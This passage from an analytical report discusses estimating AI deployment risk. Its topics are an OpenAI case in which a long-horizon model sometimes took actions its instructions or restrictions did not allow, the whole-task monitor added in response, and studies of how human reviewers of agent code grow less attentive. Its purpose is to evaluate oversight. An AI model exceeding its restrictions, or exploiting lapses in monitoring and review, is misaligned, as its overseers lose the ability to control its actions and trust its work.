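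Developers could combine the two approaches by measuring elicitation probabilities on real conversations and extrapolating from the highest ones. That would make the test queries more representative, but a new tool or a new group of users could still produce failures unlike any in those conversations.

Outside testers rarely have access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. Public conversations can therefore replace company data for rough estimates of chat behaviour, at least for OpenAI's models.

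### A deployment that OpenAI paused and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes behaviour that tests before deployment had not covered. While some OpenAI employees had limited access to a model designed to work alone for long periods, it sometimes took actions that its instructions or restrictions did not allow. OpenAI noticed this through its monitoring and paused access.

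OpenAI then wrote new tests from the incidents and trained the model to keep track of its instructions during long tasks. It also changed its oversight by adding a monitor that reviews a whole task and can pause it and alert the user. Many existing controls checked one action at a time, and a series of acceptable actions could still lead to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI also made long tasks easier for users to inspect.

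Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and by July 20, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The replay gives evidence about d, the chance of catching a violation, for violations like the earlier ones. It does not show how often violations happen, because every case came from a task that had already gone wrong. It also leaves out failures that nobody noticed the first time, which are probably harder to catch. OpenAI points out that the model may not repeat its action in a replay, because of randomness and an imperfect copy of the environment. A replay in which the model behaves well does not test whether the monitor would catch a violation,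 so the sample size for estimating d is the number of replays in which the model misbehaved again. That number may be much smaller than the number of cases.

The absence of observed circumventions in the weeks after the restart is evidence about the whole system, including the retrained model, the new monitor, and users who may have become more careful, but it doesn't show which of these helped. The record also includes only what OpenAI observed, so it would look the same if a circumvention had escaped the monitor.

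The strength of the evidence from these weeks depends on how many tasks the model completed, which OpenAI does not report. If it completed 1,000 independent tasks and the monitor would have caught any serious circumvention, a clean record would put the usual 95% upper limit at about 0.3% per task. At that rate, about 30 serious circumventions would be expected in the next 10,000 tasks. Companies also pause deployments after bad periods, so a quiet period after a pause is partly to be expected by chance. If serious incidents happened at random once a month on average and nothing had changed, there would still be a 37% chance of a month without one.

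A forecast made before this deployment would have needed a violation rate and rules for the pause and restart. In the factory schemes, the long-run figures depended heavily on what happened after a stop. OpenAI designed the new monitor in response to the failures it found, so nobody could have simulated the later part of this deployment in advance. A developer could still simulate the pause and treat the period after a restart as a new deployment that needs its own estimate.

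### How users' supervision changes with experience

OpenAI's new monitor leaves the final decision to the user, and users are the main overseers in many deployments. The best evidence on how individual overseers change with experience comes from people who check code written by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews made over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by agents in public software projects.

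Reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Grouping the reviews into ten levels of experience gives a larger rise, from 27.9% to 42.4%. The comparison of halves is more reliable because both halves include every reviewer. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the lowest and highest levels of experience. Over time, 52% of reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

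Yu and colleagues think that reviewers became less careful out of habit. They point out that the people who increased their approvals most also reduced their comments most, and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. But both patterns would also appear if the agents' code had improved. Better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, and all four main agents received updates during the study. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule out an improvement.

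For a safety estimate, the reason for the trend matters more than the trend itself. If the code improved, v fell and d may have stayed the same, but if reviewers became careless, d fell and the risk of an undetected problem rose. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by occasionally inserting changes with known flaws and measuring how many the reviewers caught at each level of experience.

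Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, and argues that many users must be clicking without reading. It used this figure to justify making automated checks the default. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly all the requests were safe. Anthropic has more direct evidence from a test with dangerous commands, in which reviewers caught fewer of them as a session went on.

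Experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent run without approval, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists other possible reasons for the greater autonomy, including more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

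*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and that the rate was stable over time. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because the overall rate can stay steady while each user's rate rises if new users keep joining. Users also objected to the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts, but objections to visible mistakes don't show that users would notice a deliberate violation that the model had hidden.

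Differences between people may matter as much as changes over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. The violations that get through might therefore be concentrated among a few developers who hardly check anything, so a simulation should sample each developer's habits once and keep them for all of that developer's tasks.

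The same study suggests, as a hypothesis for later work, that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. Testing this would require records of what the agents did and what their users checked, but only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited their agents' actions.
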